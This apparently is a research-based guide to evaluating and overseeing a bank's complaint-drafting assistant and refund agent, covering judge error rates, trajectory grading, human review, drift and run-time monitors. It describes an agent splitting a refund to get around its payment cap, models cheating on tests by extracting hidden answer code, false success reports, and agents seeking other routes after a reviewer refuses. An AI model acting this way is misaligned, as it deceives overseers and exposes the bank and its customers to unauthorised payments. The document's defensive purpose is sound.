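A judge becomes economical when the bank uses it many times. But measuring its error rates once and applying them to every later version of the drafting assistant can produce false improvements. For example, a new prompt might make the letters more fluent but no more accurate. If the fluency makes mistakes harder for the judge to detect, its specificity could fall from 60% to 45%, and it would then pass 92% of letters. With the old error rates, the corrected score would rise from 86% to 90%, although the share of good letters hadn't changed.

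Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another on biology questions. When both models' scores were corrected using the same judge error rates, the better model appeared 33 points less accurate, and the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge was much worse at spotting the better model's mistakes than the other model's.

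Fiedler recommends reporting *Youden's J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each system under comparison. The bank's judge has a J of 0.58. The correction divides by J, so a J near zero magnifies every error in the estimates.

An alternative called *PPI++* starts with the experts' labels and uses the judge only to adjust the estimate. Suppose experts rate 84% of a random sample of letters as good. The judge passes 88% of that sample and 90% of all letters. The sample therefore seems slightly worse than average, so the method raises the 84% by some fraction of the 2-point difference, to at most 86%. The fraction is smaller for a poor judge, so a useless judge has little effect on the estimate.

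PPI++ performed best in Fiedler's tests, but on the biology questions it still overstated the 4.8-point lead as 13 to 15 points. It also needs new labels for every version of the system. The bank should budget for these labels, since the main reason to keep a judge is to compare versions.

### From the letter to what happens next

The drafting assistant's output is the letter, and the outcome is whether the bank resolved the complaint correctly. Even a perfect letter can promise a refund that the bank never pays.

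To check outcomes, the bank could have an expert decide a random sample of closed complaints from scratch and compare those decisions with what the customers received. This is better than counting how many customers complain again within a month, because customers who have given up also stay silent. Staff may have corrected the assistant's drafts, so the outcomes reflect the work of both. To evaluate the assistant alone, the bank also has to grade the original drafts.

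The refund agent's outcome has three parts: the state of the account, the message to the customer, and any *side effects*, which are changes the task did not call for. Testers write down the expected changes before the run. For the £35 complaint, they expect one £35 credit to the customer's account and one letter stating that amount. Testers copy all the records in the simulated bank before and after the run, and software lists the differences. A changed address or a second letter is a side effect, even if the refund is correct. In some test cases, the correct outcome is for no money to move.

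This method also reveals runs in which the agent reports that it has finished but the records are wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this *false success* and detects it using tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that scores agents by the final state of a database.

### Right refund, wrong route

End-state checks cannot replace grading the trajectory that testers already collect. Consider two runs:

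- *The right sum by a forbidden route.* The bank has charged a customer the same £240 fee twice. The claim is above £200, so the agent should pass it to staff. Instead it pays her £120 twice. She has exactly what the bank owed her, and the end-state check passes. But the agent has found a way around its cap, and next time it could use the same trick to pay a false claim for £2,000.
- *The wrong sum by a permitted route.* The policy says that the bank refunds a duplicate fee and any interest on it. The agent makes every lookup in the right order, opens only the right account and stays within the cap. It refunds £35 but overlooks £2.10 of interest. A check of its steps against the rules passes, and the customer is still £2.10 short.

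Suppose that testers grade 300 runs both ways:

| | Followed the rules | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right end state | 279 | 12 |
| Wrong end state | 6 | 3 |

The agent scores 97% on the end state and 95% on its conduct, but only 93% of runs are right in both respects.

Published results suggest that the gap can be far larger. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a correct result reached by improper means a *corrupt success*, and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Examples include skipping a required policy check and inventing a communication. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 tau2-bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, and found at least one violation in 48.

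Many of these violations may have been harmless. In the wider set of runs that *Willful Disobedience* examined, 449 of 723 violations were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. The bank should therefore sort its rules by seriousness before testing. A run should fail if the agent splits a payment, but combining text and a tool call in one message should only go on a list of things to fix.

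A model judge can grade conduct that software cannot check, but it tends to ignore faulty reasoning and grade only on whether the final result is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this tendency among the biases of model judges. Testers can reduce the risk by hiding the final result from the judge when it grades the agent's steps.

### One set of runs, three scores

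Testers also have to decide how to count a run that reaches the right result by breaking a rule. The research organisation METR showed how much this can matter when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

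GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
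|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

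The bank's 300 runs show the same effect on a smaller scale. The success rate is 93% if testers count rule-breaking as failure and 97% if they ignore it. If they leave out the 15 runs that broke a rule, the rate rises to 98% (279 out of 285).

When deciding whether to release the agent, the bank should count a refund that breaks the rules as a failure, because it would not accept one in live use. But someone assessing the agent's effective autonomy needs to know what it can achieve when it ignores the rules, so refunds made by breaking them are important evidence. The bank should choose the main scoring rule before testing and publish the other counts beside the main score.

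### When the test itself is wrong

A score can also be wrong because the test cases are faulty. In SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, models change real software and hidden tests check the result. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

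An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, software agents examined each task and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there could be more broken tasks. A separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

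The best score of 80.3% suggests that models pass some broken tasks, because no model could score much above 70% if all of those tasks were impossible to pass. Some tests are weak enough to accept incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

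The four main faults OpenAI found could all occur in the bank's own tests:

| Fault | Example at the bank | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Test too strict | Accepts "£35.00" but not "£35" | Too low |
| Missing information | Expects a refund to an account the complaint doesn't identify | Too low |
| Test too weak | Checks the refund but not other changes to the account | Too high |
| Misleading instructions | Case uses last year's policy, answer key uses this year's | Usually too low |

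A few such faults can change the release decision. If the limit is 1% wrong decisions, three overly strict test cases in 300 would make a perfect agent appear to fail 1% of the time, and the upper end of its confidence interval would be well above the limit.

Before using a test case, the bank should have two employees solve it independently, with only the information the agent will have. If they disagree with each other or with the answer key, the case needs to be fixed. After testing, someone should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures, because developers rarely report that a test is too easy.

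## Placing human review where it can catch errors

A corrected pass rate doesn't show which letters are bad, so the bank still needs human review to stop a particular letter or payment. The bank must decide which cases a person sees and when, and then check whether that person catches errors.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | No error escapes just because nobody looked | Expensive; attention fades when almost every case is fine |
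| Review on triggers, such as a large sum, an uncertain answer or a breached threshold | Staff spend their time on the cases most likely to be wrong or costly | Errors that set off no trigger go through |
| Approval before an action | Prevents harm that is hard to undo | Customers wait; frequent requests invite automatic approval |
| Supervision with power to stop | No delay; a supervisor can notice patterns across cases | The first errors take effect before anyone steps in |

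The drafting assistant already has the first arrangement, because staff read every letter. The refund agent could combine the other three. Triggers would select the payments that need approval, and a supervisor would watch the rest.

A review trigger based on something software can always check, such as the size of a refund, is much more dependable than one based on a model's uncertainty, because a model can be wrong without being uncertain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a language model that labels what an agent's tools can do, so that a user can ban whole kinds of action. In simulated bans, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. Sending low-confidence labels to a person cut this only to 11%, because the model had made most of its mistakes with high confidence. This review also raised unnecessary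 interruptions from 4% to 7%.

The agent's speed matters most for supervision. If complaints arrive evenly over a 40-hour week, the refund agent handles 50 an hour. A supervisor who takes half an hour to notice a fault and stop the agent lets through 25 more cases, worth at most £5,000 in total.

### When the reviewer arrives after the payment

Grant Thornton proposes human review after output evaluation, which works for the drafting assistant. But the refund agent has already paid the refund by the time its letter is ready, so a reviewer at that point can stop only the letter.

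Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. For the refund agent, having enough time means the review must happen after the agent decides the refund amount in step 5 and before step 6.

*Information* is harder to provide. Suppose the search in step 4 fails to return an earlier refund of the same fee. The reviewer sees two identical fees, the right policy and a proposed payment of £35, and everything on her screen supports paying. Burugupalli and colleagues warn that a reviewer late in the process may be unable to detect that an earlier search missed a record. The bank could show her what the agent searched for and what it found. Also showing her the result of the separate software check for earlier refunds would be safer still.

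*Authority* means that the agent must not be able to get around a reviewer's refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents by design look for another path when someone denies a request. If the reviewer refuses £35, the agent might try £20 and then £15. The payment system should lock the case after a refusal and accept an approval only for the exact sum and account the reviewer saw.

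Review can also come too early. After a person approves the agent's plan in step 1, the agent can still skip the search in that plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

### What the bank gets for its hours

Suppose that 2% of the refund agent's 2,000 weekly decisions are wrong, which makes 40 errors. A review takes five minutes, and reviewers detect 70% of the errors they see. The bank can review everything, or only 400 cases selected by triggers, which contain 60% of the errors:

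| | All 2,000 cases | 400 triggered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 167 hours | 33 hours |
| Errors in front of a reviewer | 40 | 24 |
| Errors caught | 28 | about 17 |
| Errors missed | 12 | about 23 |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Reviewing every letter requires more than four full-time employees and takes nearly as long as the 200 hours staff would need to write the letters themselves. Triggered review catches three times as many errors per hour as full review but misses almost twice as many in total.

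Of the 23 errors the bank misses, 16 never reach a reviewer, so better reviewers could reduce the misses only to 16. The bank would need better triggers to go lower. If the 400 reviewed cases contained 80% of the errors, the bank would miss about 18 with the same 70% reviewer detection rate.

The case for reviewing everything depends on reviewers staying alert through 2,000 cases, 98% of which are correct. If their detection rate fell to 42%, they would catch 17 errors, the same number as triggered review, but do five times the work.

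The bank can't know that the cases its triggers select contain 60% of the errors unless someone also reviews some of the cases they leave out. Reviewing a random 100 of those 1,600 cases each week would take about eight hours. At a 1% error rate, the samples would contain about 13 errors over three months, and reviewers would find about nine. This rough check would reveal a trigger that had stopped working. The bank should also add up the money involved in the errors, because the cases selected by a trigger on large sums may contain 60% of the errors and a much larger share of the losses.

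### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The 70% is an assumption, and recent evidence suggests it could be optimistic. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

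One group had to approve or deny every action, and approved 40.3% of the seven unrequested ones. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. This group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. People in a third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

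The second group's result is evidence against triggers. The model selected well, since seven in ten requests deserved a refusal, but people still approved almost half of the requests that did. Reviewing fewer requests did not make them noticeably stricter. The first group spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. All three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

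Yan's participants had no real money or privacy at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. The third group's result is somewhat less reliable because Yan later recruited extra people for that group alone. Trained complaints staff with five minutes per case should do better than any of the three groups, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

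Expert reviewers can miss errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. A scientific paper is much harder to check than a refund, so the bank's staff will probably catch a larger share of errors, but the bank shouldn't assume a rate it hasn't measured.

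Many people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents that work on users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the user was approving, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

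People who receive too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. This fatigue also makes a long record of approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the bank's reviewers approve 500 refunds in a row, the bank shouldn't take that as evidence that the agent no longer needs approval.

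Mitchell and colleagues connect the problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an *irony of automation*. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas with an agent, a person has to authorise actions while a plan of many steps is already under way. That is a real difference, but part of their evidence for lasting harm comes from self-reports and from a study of people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from checking refunds.

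Mitchell and colleagues suggest practical measures that are easy enough to try, though they draw them from earlier research on automation and do not test them on agents. Staff could review related cases in a batch, take enforced breaks and regularly handle complaints without AI. A reviewer could also enter her own decision before she sees the agent's. At the bank, she would read the complaint and the account, then type in £35 or £0. This takes longer, but it prevents the agent's figure from influencing hers.

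### When output doubles and reviewers do not

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed software change that colleagues normally review before the company adopts (*merges*) it.

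Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. The total grew more, to 3.1 times its baseline, because more developers were contributing. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its baseline, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

Human review declined as a result. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

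Yet the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise.

The study can't establish that much of the old review was unnecessary. The merge rate indicates little about quality once reviewers approve more readily or software approves in their place. Developers reverse a change only if someone notices the fault, and neither measure includes undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also had no record of how many errors reviewers caught before or afterwards. They interpret the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

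The findings on workload are firmer, although they come from one company that was unusually keen on AI. Developers also chose when to start using it, and a more cautious estimate is that it multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. Whatever caused the growth, reviewers dealt with it mainly by approving more without comment. The bank should expect the same if it gives the refund agent more complaints without adding reviewers.

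Software companies disagree about the role of human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The company StrongDM is in the first camp, and its instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### Testing the review itself

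Human review is a control, so the bank has to test it too. The most direct method is to plant errors. Someone takes closed cases, changes one fact in each, and mixes ten a week into the 400 that reviewers see. One case might have the wrong account, and another might have a refund that the bank has already paid. The payment system must reject these payments even if a reviewer approves them, and the bank should check that it does before planting any errors.

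After ten weeks, reviewers have seen 100 planted errors. If they caught 70, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 60% to 78%. The bank should also break the result down by type of error. If reviewers catch nearly every wrong sum but hardly any earlier refunds, their screen probably doesn't show earlier refunds, and training won't fix that. As with model judges, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so their detection rate for real errors could be lower.

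*Override rates* require no extra data collection but are ambiguous by themselves. With 24 errors in 400 cases and 70% detection, reviewers should reject about 17 refund decisions a week, or 4%. If the rate drops to 1%, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking. If reviewers still catch 70% of the planted errors, the agent is probably better, but if that rate has dropped too, the review is failing. A second person should also re-decide some of the rejected cases, because reviewers can reject correct decisions.

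*Time per case* gives an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when cases become more complex. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a refund can't have read the complaint and checked the account. But requiring a minimum time would achieve little, because staff could leave a case open while doing something else.

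Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an output. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of complaints closed has a reason to approve outputs even when she sees errors in them.

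### Doubts at the Bank of England's roundtables

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three roundtables on obstacles to adopting AI, two with banks and one with insurers, held in late 2025. Several participants said that firms' traditional approach to validating models would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They no longer thought firms could rely on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. The summary also reports that agentic AI challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop". It names no speakers and gives no figures, so it is evidence of firms' concerns but not of how often review fails.

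Several roundtable participants suggested putting more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. In its April response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England cited the roundtables as evidence that the industry welcomed its flexible, outcomes-focused regulation.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be ..." and that more sophisticated governance might be needed (Breeden, 2026).

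The AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank and the FCA convene, has discussed what could replace it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record one member's view that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time, and not just its outputs. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that members suggested *wargaming*, which means simulating adverse events to see how a system responds, and discussed *execution boundaries*, which separate a model's reasoning from the ordinary software that carries out its actions. These are members' views and not the policy of either regulator.

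The replies make a convincing case against having a person approve everything, since the invented bank could hardly justify 167 hours of review a week. They make a weaker case for removing people altogether, because an execution boundary can block a payment of £201 but can't determine whether an unclear complaint deserves £35. The bank could leave exact checks, such as the search for an earlier refund, to software, which doesn't tire, and save its reviewers' 33 hours for cases that need judgement.

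Stopping an agent can also do harm. At the February meeting, some members worried that using a kill switch to shut off a system could also hold up payments across the financial system. The bank's stop button should therefore disable only the refund agent's login, so salaries and card payments still go through.

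## Monitoring the system in use

Test results describe the system as it was when the bank tested it. *Drift* is a change in a system's behaviour over time, away from what the bank validated. It can have several causes:

| What changes | Example at the bank | How the bank finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the tested model | Supplier's notice, or the version number in the log |
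| Prompt | A developer adds a sentence about tone | The bank's own change record |
| Documents | A new fee policy comes into force | Source register |
| Tools | The payment team switches its tool from pounds to pence | Perhaps only from a wrong payment |
| Users | Customers' AI assistants start writing longer complaints | Statistics on the complaints |
| Tasks | The bank launches an account with different fees | The product team, or unfamiliar complaints |

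The bank makes some of these changes itself and can test them first. Suppliers make others without telling the bank, so Steptoe suggests that banks check whether their contracts require notice of material changes.

An agent's accumulated history may also cause it to drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) examines groups of agents over long interactions and claims that pre-release tests, which typically last fewer than 50 turns, catch only 25% of eventual drift cases. The figure comes from one author's study and is tentative. The refund agent should be less prone to this drift because it starts afresh after about eight steps, unless the bank lets it keep a memory between complaints.

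Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because nobody has to grade any replies. The textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) lists statistical tests for this, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of last month's complaints concerned sums below £50 and 60% of this week's do, the gap at £50 is 10 percentage points. With 2,000 complaints in each group, any gap above about 4 points is significant at the 5% level. The test is so sensitive that it will often flag harmless changes, and it can't show whether the replies have become worse.

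### What to record

According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations have reliable ways to assess the quality of outputs in live use beyond basic error rates and response times. Both measures would look normal even if the drafting assistant quoted the wrong fee in every letter, so many organisations would not notice that replies had got worse.

The bank could track the following measures. Most need a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a fall can be as worrying as a rise.

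| Measure | System | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Both | Retrieval returns an old policy | Better letters, or graders who miss more |
| Refusals | Both | A document is missing | The system decides without evidence |
| Cost per case | Both | Longer prompts, or an agent stuck in a loop | The software fetches fewer documents |
| Staff corrections | Assistant | Worse drafts | Better drafts, or staff who have stopped reading |
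| Tool errors | Agent | Another team has changed a tool | A repaired tool, or errors that no longer reach the log |
| Blocked actions | Agent | More attacks, or an agent that oversteps | A guardrail has stopped working |
| Steps per run | Agent | Repeated searches | Skipped checks |
| Escalations to staff | Agent | Harder complaints | The agent pays cases it should hand over |
| Refunds paid | Agent | Customers have found wording that works | The agent refuses valid claims |

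Some measures are more useful when read together. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends an alert when high user satisfaction coincides with more bypassed safety filters or leaks of personal data. Satisfaction is also worth reading alongside refunds, because customers who receive £200 they weren't owed are unlikely to complain.

### Reconstructing a run

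These measures can show that something has changed, but the bank needs a record of individual runs to find out what happened in each one. For the refund agent, the log should contain:

- the complaint, and a reference number that links every step to it
- the versions of the model, prompt, settings and tools
- the text of each retrieved document, with its version
- every tool call with its exact values, and the raw reply
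- anything a guardrail blocked, and any approval, with the name of the person who gave it
- the letter, and the state of the account afterwards
- the time of each step

Commercial tools cover part of this list. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes a widely used tool, LangSmith, which records the chain of steps and, for each model call, the input, output, duration and amount of text processed. The bank has to add the state of the account and the approvals from its own systems. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* also calls for a record of who approved each change to the system's instructions or randomness settings. Without that record, an investigator who sees that refunds rose on a Tuesday might not know that someone had edited the prompt on Monday.

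Running the agent again cannot replace the log, because the model may take a different path the second time and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. The log also has to hold the policy text itself, since a link would lead to the current policy, which may have changed since the run.

*Springdrift* (2026) argues that people cannot trust a long-lived agent, however capable, unless they can reconstruct its decisions. It describes an agent that operated on 19 of 23 days, with logs detailed enough for its developers to do this afterwards. The developers call their evidence limited, and one agent over three weeks shows only that such logging is feasible.

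The bank can test its log before release, which would also fill the gap in Grant Thornton's list of tests. A validator picks ten simulated refunds at random and tries to explain each one using only the log. If she can't tell which policy the agent had read, the log is incomplete.

### Normal, warning and stop

For each measure, the bank sets a normal range, a warning level at which somebody investigates, and a stop level at which it takes the system out of use. Suppose 2% of the drafting assistant's letters normally contain a serious error, in this case an unsupported claim. Each week, staff grade 400 randomly chosen letters the same way they did before release.

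They should find about 8 errors. Chance alone will sometimes produce 10 or 11, but it produces 15 or more in only about 1.6% of weeks, so 15 is a reasonable warning level.

The bank can base the stop level on the error rate it tolerates. It accepted unsupported claims in up to 5% of letters, or 20 in a weekly sample of 400. If the assistant's error rate were exactly 5%, the sample would contain 30 or more errors in about 2% of weeks, so reaching a stop level of 30 is strong evidence that the rate is higher. If the rate jumped to 10%, the next weekly sample would reach the stop level about 96% of the time.

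Waiting for strong evidence makes sense while staff read every letter. The refund agent doesn't have that protection, and stopping it only sends complaints back to staff, so the bank could reasonably stop it at the warning level. A single payment to a stranger's account, or one disclosure of another customer's data, should stop the agent immediately, so these events don't need a range.

The more measures the bank tracks, the more false alarms it will get. If it tracks ten independent measures, each with a false alarm in 2% of weeks, it will get at least one false alarm in 18% of weeks (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about every five or six weeks. To reduce false alarms, it could require a larger change before the less important measures trigger an alert.

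The bank should also keep the ranges fixed until it validates the system again. If it recalculated them every month from the previous month's results, the error rate could rise gradually from 2% to 4% over a year without triggering an alarm.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose a new model version doubles the drafting assistant's serious errors from 2% to 4%. That is 40 extra errors a week in 2,000 letters. How many accumulate before the bank notices depends on how many letters it checks:

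| | 100 letters a week, alarm at 6 errors | 400 letters a week, alarm at 15 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a false alarm, at a 2% error rate | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Chance of an alarm each week, at a 4% error rate | 21% | 64% |
| Average wait for the alarm | 4.7 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| Extra errors in the meantime | about 190 | about 60 |
| Checking time, at five minutes a letter | 8 hours a week | 33 hours a week |

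The average wait is 1 divided by the weekly chance of an alarm. Both plans raise a false alarm less than once a year, but the larger sample detects the change three times as fast. With 100 letters, the alarm also has a 9% chance of taking more than ten weeks, by which time the extra errors exceed 400.

The larger sample takes 25 more hours a week, or 1,300 hours a year. If the error rate doubles once a year, that work prevents about 130 errors, or roughly one for every ten hours. The larger sample is easier to justify if staff also correct the mistakes they find, since the 300 extra letters contain about six errors even in a normal week.

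Lowering the alarm threshold adds no checking time. With 100 letters and an alarm at five errors instead of six, the average wait falls to 2.7 weeks. But false alarms then occur in 5% of weeks, and staff who investigate one every few months may start to ignore alarms.

The bank can do slightly better by letting evidence build up from week to week. It can keep a running score using a *cumulative sum chart*, a method from factory quality control. Each week it adds the number of errors found and subtracts 3, midway between the 2 errors it normally expects and the 4 it would expect after the change. The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 4, so two successive weeks with five errors each would trigger it. With 100 letters a week, this rule detects the change after 4.2 weeks on average instead of 4.7 and raises a false alarm about once in 91 weeks instead of once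 in 65.

### Checks that act during the run

Even 1.6 weeks is far too long for the refund agent. It handles 50 complaints an hour, so a fault that made it pay the maximum every time would cost £10,000 an hour. The usual software alarms might not help, because they detect when a system has stopped working. Steptoe notes that the OCC's framework identifies the risk of agents that keep running while they take unauthorised actions.

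The bank therefore needs *run-time monitors*, which check each run as it happens and can stop it. The fastest monitors are exact rules, such as the checks on payment orders that the bank already uses against prompt injection. Other rules could stop any run that exceeds 20 steps or repeats the same search three times.

Some faults don't break any exact rule. For example, an agent might read the earlier complaints of a customer unrelated to the case, and noticing that it had no reason to requires reading the whole run. A language model can do this, but *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) cites a benchmark in which model-based monitors faced a trade-off between missed incidents and false alarms. The paper also notes that when every event is checked, cost and delay grow with the number of events.

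The paper's remedy is to combine the two methods. The agent's events go to a separate logging environment, where a fixed rule selects pending actions for closer review. A language model then examines those actions and can block them before they take effect.

For the bank, selection makes a large difference. Suppose a model check takes three seconds and wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps:

| | Check all eight steps | Check only the payment order |
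|---|---|---|
| Checks a week | 16,000 | at most 2,000 |
| Delay per complaint | 24 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Clean runs stopped | 7.7%, or about 155 a week | 1%, or at most 20 a week |

Customers who wait days for a reply won't notice a 24-second delay, so the false stops matter more. Because the monitor checks only selected steps, it misses anything harmful in the other seven, such as looking up a stranger's account. A second fixed rule could select any request for a customer number that doesn't appear in the complaint.

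The bank also needs a check across runs, because 100 wrong refunds can each look fine on their own. Suppose the agent normally handles 50 complaints an hour, refunds about half of them and pays out £1,000 an hour in total. The payment system could suspend the agent's login once payments in any hour reach £2,000. If a fault made every refund £200, the agent would reach that limit after ten refunds, or about 24 minutes. A fault that paid £35 on every complaint would stay under the limit, because 50 such refunds come to £1,750. A separate alarm on the share of complaints that end in a refund would catch it.

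Published evidence on run-time monitors is mixed and comes mostly from tests and benchmarks. One detector of hijacked agents raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, but in AISI's July incident, unusual data transfers were enough to alert the security team. The incident shows that watching for simple signs such as outgoing traffic can be useful, but it provides little evidence of how well a model would judge an agent's intentions.

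### Continuous assurance and periodic audit

Monitoring produces evidence every week, while auditors traditionally examine a system once a year. If the drafting assistant's error rate doubles at a random time between two annual audits, the next audit is on average 26 weeks away. By then the assistant will have made about 1,040 extra errors, compared with about 60 by the time the larger weekly sample detects the change.

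This delay is the main reason for *continuous assurance*, in which an organisation keeps its evidence up to date and lets outsiders check it at any time. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that document-based audits cannot keep pace with agents, and that there are too few auditors to examine every agent. It draws a comparison with cyber security, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring of whether their defences work.

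In this framework, each claim about a system depends on a control, and each control depends on evidence that software can collect repeatedly. The bank might claim that the refund agent never pays more than £200. The control is the cap, and the evidence is a nightly test in which the payment system rejects an order for £201. If the order goes through, the claim fails immediately, and so does any broader claim that depends on it.

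That works well for a cap but less well for the quality of letters, because the framework reduces all evidence to success or failure, even though a week with 14 errors is hardly different from a week with 15. The evidence for the framework is also thin. Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks and found none ready for continuous assurance, but they wrote the benchmark themselves and then used it to rate their own framework as ready. Their only worked example applies Australian government guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work.

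*Privacy* is a serious objection to continuous monitoring. The log the bank uses to explain a refund also holds account records and complaints, some of which mention a divorce or an illness. The longer the bank keeps this second copy of confidential data, the more useful it becomes to investigators and the more dangerous in a breach. The bank can replace names with codes, restrict who may read the full text, and delete the text after a fixed period. Deletion will make some old cases impossible to reconstruct, so the bank should keep the text at least as long as customers can dispute a decision.

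Cost is another objection. The bank would spend 33 hours a week on the larger sample and would also have to pay for storage and model-based monitors. *Agent Drift* warns that if the cost of human oversight rises as agents drift, running them for long periods may no longer be economical. A fair comparison of the refund agent with human staff has to include the cost of monitoring it.

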